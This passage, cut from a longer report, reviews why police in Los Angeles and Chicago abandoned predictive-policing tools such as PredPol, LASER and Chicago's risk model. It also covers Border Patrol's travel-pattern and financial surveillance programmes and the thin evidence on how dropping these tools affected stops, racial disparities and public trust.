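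The case for an outright ban is strongest for lists that police use to visit or stop people who are not suspected of a specific crime, because each mistake affects a particular person who may not know about the score. The case is weaker for maps, since police will patrol somewhere anyway and may make few arrests, as in Pittsburgh. A rule like Santa Cruz's would help with maps by making police justify the software before they use it, though a council would need a more realistic test than a promise that the software will never perpetuate bias.

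## What changed after tools were audited or dropped

A police department can drop a forecasting tool without changing much else. Officers may keep patrolling the same streets using a different map. Even if they patrol differently, crime, racial disparities in stops and residents' trust in the police may stay the same. There is good evidence on when departments dropped their tools, some on what police did next, and very little on whether crime, disparities or trust changed.

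### Why Los Angeles and Chicago dropped their tools

| Date | Los Angeles | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | | Inspector general announces a review |
| August 2018 | Police suspend the chronic offender lists and database; police commission orders a review | |
| January 2019 | | Police launch the last version of the risk model |
| March 2019 | Inspector general publishes the review | |
| April 2019 | Police end Operation LASER | |
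| August 2019 | | Police say they will retire the model |
| September 2019 | | Federal grant ends |
| October 2019 | Commission accepts changes to the use of PredPol | |
| November 2019 | | Police retire the model |
| January 2020 | | Inspector general publishes the advisory |
| April 2020 | Police drop PredPol and launch a new strategy | |

The August 2018 suspension came seven months before the findings of the Los Angeles review appeared, so the findings cannot have caused it. Government Technology links the suspension to an uproar among civil liberties and privacy groups. The prospect of the review may also have contributed, since the commission ordered it that same month. The public did not learn of the suspension until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

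The review had a clearer influence on the rest of LASER. On 9 April 2019 the police chief, Michel Moore, told the commission that the department's data programmes had led to the lowest crime rates in years. Commissioners questioned whether the programmes worked, and the next day the department's leaders decided to end LASER. A police spokesman gave "inconsistent" data as the reason, which was close to what the inspectors had found. ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations* reported that Moore cited criticism and doubts about fairness. Campaigners from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had asked for the review, and its findings gave the department a reason to act.

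The department kept using PredPol for more than a year after the review. In October 2019 it announced that it would create a unit to oversee data-driven policing, issue periodic public reports and consult before starting any new programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data*. Officers would also stop using computers to log their time in PredPol's boxes. This removed one of the two conflicting sets of hours that the inspectors had been unable to reconcile, but it left less data for checking whether patrols happened.

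The commission accepted the changes 3–0, after police had declared an unlawful assembly and the public had left the room. One commissioner had recused herself because her charity had received $7,500 from the software company in 2014, a donation she had not disclosed at earlier meetings.

Moore dropped PredPol in a memo dated 15 April 2020, blaming a budget crisis and the pandemic. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The department got the software free in 2019, so the projection presumably covered a new contract. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told BuzzFeed News that the real cause was "the community rising up".

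The budget explains the timing better, because the department had kept PredPol through a year of hearings, protests and a critical letter from more than 400 academics. But Moore had to choose what to cut, and PredPol was an easy choice because nobody could show that it was reducing crime. The campaign and the review had both helped to make it easy to cut.

Funding is the most likely reason Chicago's programme closed. The police launched a new version of their risk model in January 2019 without a plan for running it after the federal grant and the university partnership ended. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General could not estimate what continuing would have cost. Its advisory came too late to cause the closure. The inspectors' questions during the previous year may have made the programme less attractive to save, but no published evidence shows this.

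Other departments dropped PredPol without an audit. The Los Angeles Times reported in July 2019 that many stopped using it because the software did not help reduce crime and told officers what they already knew. Santa Cruz's police stopped forecasting in 2017, three years before the city banned it, so the ban did not end any patrols, though it may stop a future chief from bringing forecasting back.

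### What happened to PredPol's technology

In August 2023 the chief executive of SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, told investors that the company had begun taking on the engineers, patents and customers of Geolitica, formerly PredPol. Geolitica was to stop operating at the end of the year. The Markup did not publish its test of the software's forecasts for Plainfield until October, so the test cannot have caused the closure.

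Geolitica's methods therefore outlasted the company. A department that once bought PredPol could now get similar forecasts as one function of a larger package. Oakland's privacy commission had already found a forecasting function inside a product for analysing crime reports. Rules that cover what software does, such as the bans in Santa Cruz and Oakland, still apply after a product changes its name or owner.

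### The new strategy in Los Angeles

The LAPD dropped PredPol and launched its replacement, Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing, in the same month. The strategy's guidebook, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021), promises more work with residents, more help for victims and an assessment of every project. It also keeps much of the earlier approach.

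| Task | Before | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing neighbourhoods | LASER zones drawn by analysts | "Neighborhood Engagement Areas" chosen by analysts |
| Forecasting property crime | PredPol's boxes | "Algorithm-generated density maps" and heat maps |
| Checking patrol time | Dosage | Officers' location data, to ensure "adequate time" in focus areas |
| Choosing people | Chronic offender points | Suspects' descriptions, recent releases from custody and past records of similar crimes |

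The last row comes from Moore's April 2019 memo, not the guidebook. Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program* reports that the memo also proposed looking for "micro" hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet. These would have been the same size as PredPol's boxes.

Hackman and colleagues write that analysts looking for crime patterns will use "only" four kinds of data, but they list five: the type of crime, its location, its date and time, the day of the week, and any other element that an investigation or operation needs, such as information about suspects or vehicles. The fifth is so broad that the promise does little to limit what analysts can use.

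Architecture of Surveillance's *Neighborhood Engagement Areas*, a page on a campaign website, calls the strategy a rebranding of LASER and hot-spot policing. It draws on police records that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition obtained. One of the new areas was a supermarket in East Hollywood, and a local organiser photographed a mobile police station outside it in 2022. In LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, campaigners argue that non-profits seeking reform help the state withstand campaigns for abolition.

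The charge that police only rebranded predictive policing is well supported for place-based work, since analysts still pick areas from crime data and commanders still track how long officers spend there. The charge is weaker for the targeting of individuals, because police stopped scoring people with points and issuing bulletins about them.

The strategy does include a real alternative to patrolling hot spots. The Community Safety Partnership, which began in 2011, assigns officers to particular housing estates and parks to run youth programmes, get to know residents and deal with crime over the long term. It had grown to ten sites by early 2020. Hackman and colleagues write that crime at the sites has fallen significantly, but they don't compare them with similar estates, so the fall may have had other causes.

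Replacing PredPol with heat maps may not have made patrols fairer. In a Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, PredPol usually spread police more evenly than heat maps did. In Los Angeles, the switch probably made little difference either way, because officers spent so little time in PredPol's boxes.

Chicago's police also kept an important part of their programme, the warning visits to people's homes, after retiring the scores. Officers had always had other ways of choosing whom to visit. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General warned that people chosen in those ways could still face tougher charges if police arrested them again. It also noted that the department might build new models and meant to offer the old ones as examples to other cities.

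### Border Patrol and suspicious journeys

While city police were dropping forecasts, a federal agency was expanding its own. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, describe a programme that began about a decade ago and monitors millions of drivers across the United States:

1. Cameras record number plates. Some are hidden in the barrels and drums used at roadworks.
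2. An algorithm flags cars whose journeys look unusual, judging by their starting point, destination and route.
3. An agent reviews the flag and may ask local police to stop the car.
4. An officer finds a traffic violation to justify the stop, then questions the driver and may search the car.

When police stop a driver because of a federal tip but hide the tip, they call it a "whisper" or "wall" stop. Drivers are usually flagged on a guess that they are smuggling now, not a forecast that they will commit a crime later, but the effect on them is similar to that of person-based forecasting. Taking short trips to the border region, using back roads or driving a rental car can raise suspicion.

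In February 2025, after a request from Border Patrol, a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He was delivering packages for a small trucking firm. Officers found no contraband but arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him, and the firm's owner estimated his legal fees at $20,000.

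Deputies held another driver, Alek Schott, at the roadside for more than an hour in 2022, after he had made an overnight business trip to a town about 80 miles from the border. They found nothing, and one deputy remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

How often these stops uncover a crime is unknown. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that 85% of the stops turned up contraband once he learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another region knew of no seizures based on travel patterns alone. An auditor could find out from a log of every flagged car, including those that police let pass, and a comparison with drivers stopped for the same traffic violations without a tip.

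Local reforms offer limited protection. A city council that votes on its police department's equipment has no vote on federal cameras, and officers can still receive tips by phone or group chat. Oakland's ban on using other people's forecasts might cover such a tip, but only if the officer knew an algorithm had produced it. Some counties in California and Illinois also reported searching plate records for Border Patrol's parent agency, even though state law bans sharing data with federal immigration authorities.

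Federal money also brings local police into the network through Operation Stonegarden, a grant programme that pays for plate readers and overtime. The programme distributed $342 million in four years, and Congress has allocated $450 million for the next four. The ACLU's model ordinance would require police to get their council's approval before applying for a grant to buy such readers, but few places have an ordinance like this.

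Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency asking for details and warning of "unchecked government power", according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026) reported that residents of Southern California were noticing new plate readers that appeared to belong to Border Patrol.

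The agency also studies people's finances. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed the existence of "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams", which send tips to local police about people not suspected of any specific crime. In May 2026, police in Montana stopped Kyle Olson after an analyst reported financial activity he associated with drug trafficking. They told Olson that something was obscuring his number plate.

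The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* reports that they found cannabis products from his job at a licensed California farm, and that he was later charged with driving under the influence. The agency said its work complied with the law and privacy protections. But EPIC's *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* says it has refused to explain how it got the financial records. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it obtained them legally.

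### Missing evidence on stops and crime

No published study appears to measure how dropping a forecasting tool affected stops, arrests, crime or racial disparities. The best available data for Los Angeles are in the *Review of Stops Conducted by the Los Angeles Police Department in 2019* (2020), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. Officers stopped 712,408 people in 2019, 672,569 of them on their own initiative rather than in response to a call. Of the people stopped on officers' initiative, 46% were Hispanic, 27% Black and 18% White. Black people were over-represented, and searches of Black and Hispanic people turned up contraband less often than searches of White people.

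These figures can serve as a baseline for a study, but they do not show the effects of reform, because the chronic offender lists had stopped before the year began, LASER ended in April, and PredPol was in use throughout. They do suggest that PredPol had little influence on the total number of stops. Officers made about 88 stops a day on their own initiative in each of the city's 21 areas. In early 2019, they spent roughly two hours a day in PredPol's boxes in each area. If they stopped one person per hour there, those stops would make up only about 2% of the 88.

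The inspectors also found larger racial disparities in traffic stops by gang units and other crime-suppression teams than in stops by traffic officers. A rule about when those teams may stop a car for a broken light could therefore affect more people than ending PredPol did.

Simply comparing 2019 with 2021 would not isolate the effect of dropping the software. The pandemic began just before the LAPD dropped PredPol, the new strategy started in the same month, and the department had moved its Metropolitan Division away from crime-suppression stops. PredPol's formula is public, so researchers could run it on old crime records and compare boxes that just made the daily list with boxes that just missed it. This would account for most of these changes. The pandemic, for example, should have affected both groups in much the same way.

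Suppose officers made this many stops in each group. The numbers are invented.

| | Year before withdrawal | Year after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that just made the list | 6,000 | 2,700 |
| Boxes that just missed it | 5,000 | 2,500 |

Stops halved in the boxes that just missed the list. If stops had also halved in the listed boxes, those boxes would have had 3,000 in the second year. They had 2,700, so dropping the software reduced stops there by about 300, or 10%. Allowing for chance, the true reduction would probably be between 4% and 16%. Researchers should compare proportions, because subtracting the raw numbers would attribute 800 fewer stops to the withdrawal and include much of the pandemic's effect.

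Researchers could repeat the calculation for each racial group, for searches that found contraband and for car thefts reported by victims. They would also need officers' location data to check whether patrols in the listed boxes had fallen. If the new heat maps kept sending officers to the same places, the study would measure the effect of switching maps rather than of ending forecasts.

*Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (2020) offers a useful model for a study of several cities. New York's police precincts began a neighbourhood policing programme at different times from 2015, so precincts that had not yet started could be compared with those that had. The study counted violent crimes, arrests for minor offences and "proactive" arrests, meaning those for 55 offences that police usually discover themselves. PredPol's customers also left at different times,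 and cities have passed surveillance ordinances in different years since 2016, so researchers could use the same approach to study both.

The New York study measured racial disparity as the number of proactive arrests of Black people minus the number for White people. This measure can mislead when arrests fall for everyone. If arrests drop from 300 to 150 for Black people and from 100 to 50 for White people, the gap halves, but police are still arresting three Black people for every White person. A study of cities that dropped forecasting around 2020 would need to report the ratio of Black to White arrests as well.

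Cities also choose whether to change their policies. Those that pass ordinances may already have been growing more cautious about policing, and departments that cancelled PredPol may have done so because officers ignored it. If officers ignored it, cancelling would appear to have no effect, even if forecasts matter where officers follow them. Researchers would need patrol records from before the cancellation to check whether officers had followed the forecasts.

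### Openness and public trust

The LAPD had at least some data on public trust. Hackman and colleagues cite weekly surveys by ELUCD from 2018 and 2019, which found that support for the police was high overall but varied between neighbourhoods. They also promise to hold commanders as responsible for public sentiment as for crime figures. No published analysis appears to compare trust before and after the city dropped its tools. Most of the available evidence comes from survey experiments, in which people respond to invented or simplified cases.

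*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* describes two German experiments with more than 3,000 people in total. In the policing parts, participants made ten choices, each time picking one of two burglary forecasting programs or neither. The programs differed in cost, public involvement, openness and the share of burglaries they predicted, which was usually 5%, 10% or 15%.

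Respondents valued openness about as much as a four-percentage-point increase in the share of burglaries predicted. They valued testing by independent experts no more than letting the police see how the program worked. Most of the case for audits depends on the difference between the two, but respondents either did not see it or did not care about it. They also preferred a secret program that predicted 10% of burglaries, at the lowest price, to having no program.

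The researchers conclude that people will give up openness for small gains in effectiveness. But four points is a large gain for real forecasting. In the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm's advantage over the analysts was less than three points. Judging by the German figures, people would have preferred openness to that improvement, although the trial and the experiments measured accuracy over different areas and periods. Participants in the experiments also saw nothing about false alarms, unequal stops or audit findings, any of which might have changed their choices.

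Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,200 American adults for *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, varying the description that each person read. People were more supportive of AI use by their local sheriff than by the FBI. Telling them that an agency lacked the staff or expertise to use AI properly made no difference. Overall, they supported predictive policing about as much as software that looks for police misconduct. There was some evidence that Black Americans were less supportive of predictive policing, so an average can hide opposition among the people most exposed to a tool.

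Despite the preference for local control, local police do not necessarily handle these tools better. A local sheriff was responsible for the harassment of residents in Pasco County, and Chicago's police department lacked a plan, up-to-date training and a copy of its own model. If the public gives little weight to such weaknesses, a city cannot treat public trust as a sign that its police are ready to use a forecast.

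Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, found that explaining an automated decision raised trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection did, though the effects varied with the kind of decision. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two Dutch experiments, with 717 and 1,005 people, in which any explanation increased trust in a police tool that advises members of the public. People using that tool are seeking a service, and someone whom officers stop because of a forecast may react quite differently to an explanation.

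Oversight does not reliably raise trust either. In another survey experiment, *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy*, involving a civilian review board in misconduct cases did not generally make people see the police as more legitimate. When the board disagreed with the police chief, trust in both could fall. A critical audit might have the same effect, but that would not mean the audit had failed, because some tools deserve less trust than they get.

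*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) examines both how much participants, including 12 retired Dutch police officers, trusted a predictive policing system and whether that trust was appropriate. Studies of reform could do the same by testing whether residents and officers trust an accurate tool more than an inaccurate one after seeing each tool's audit.
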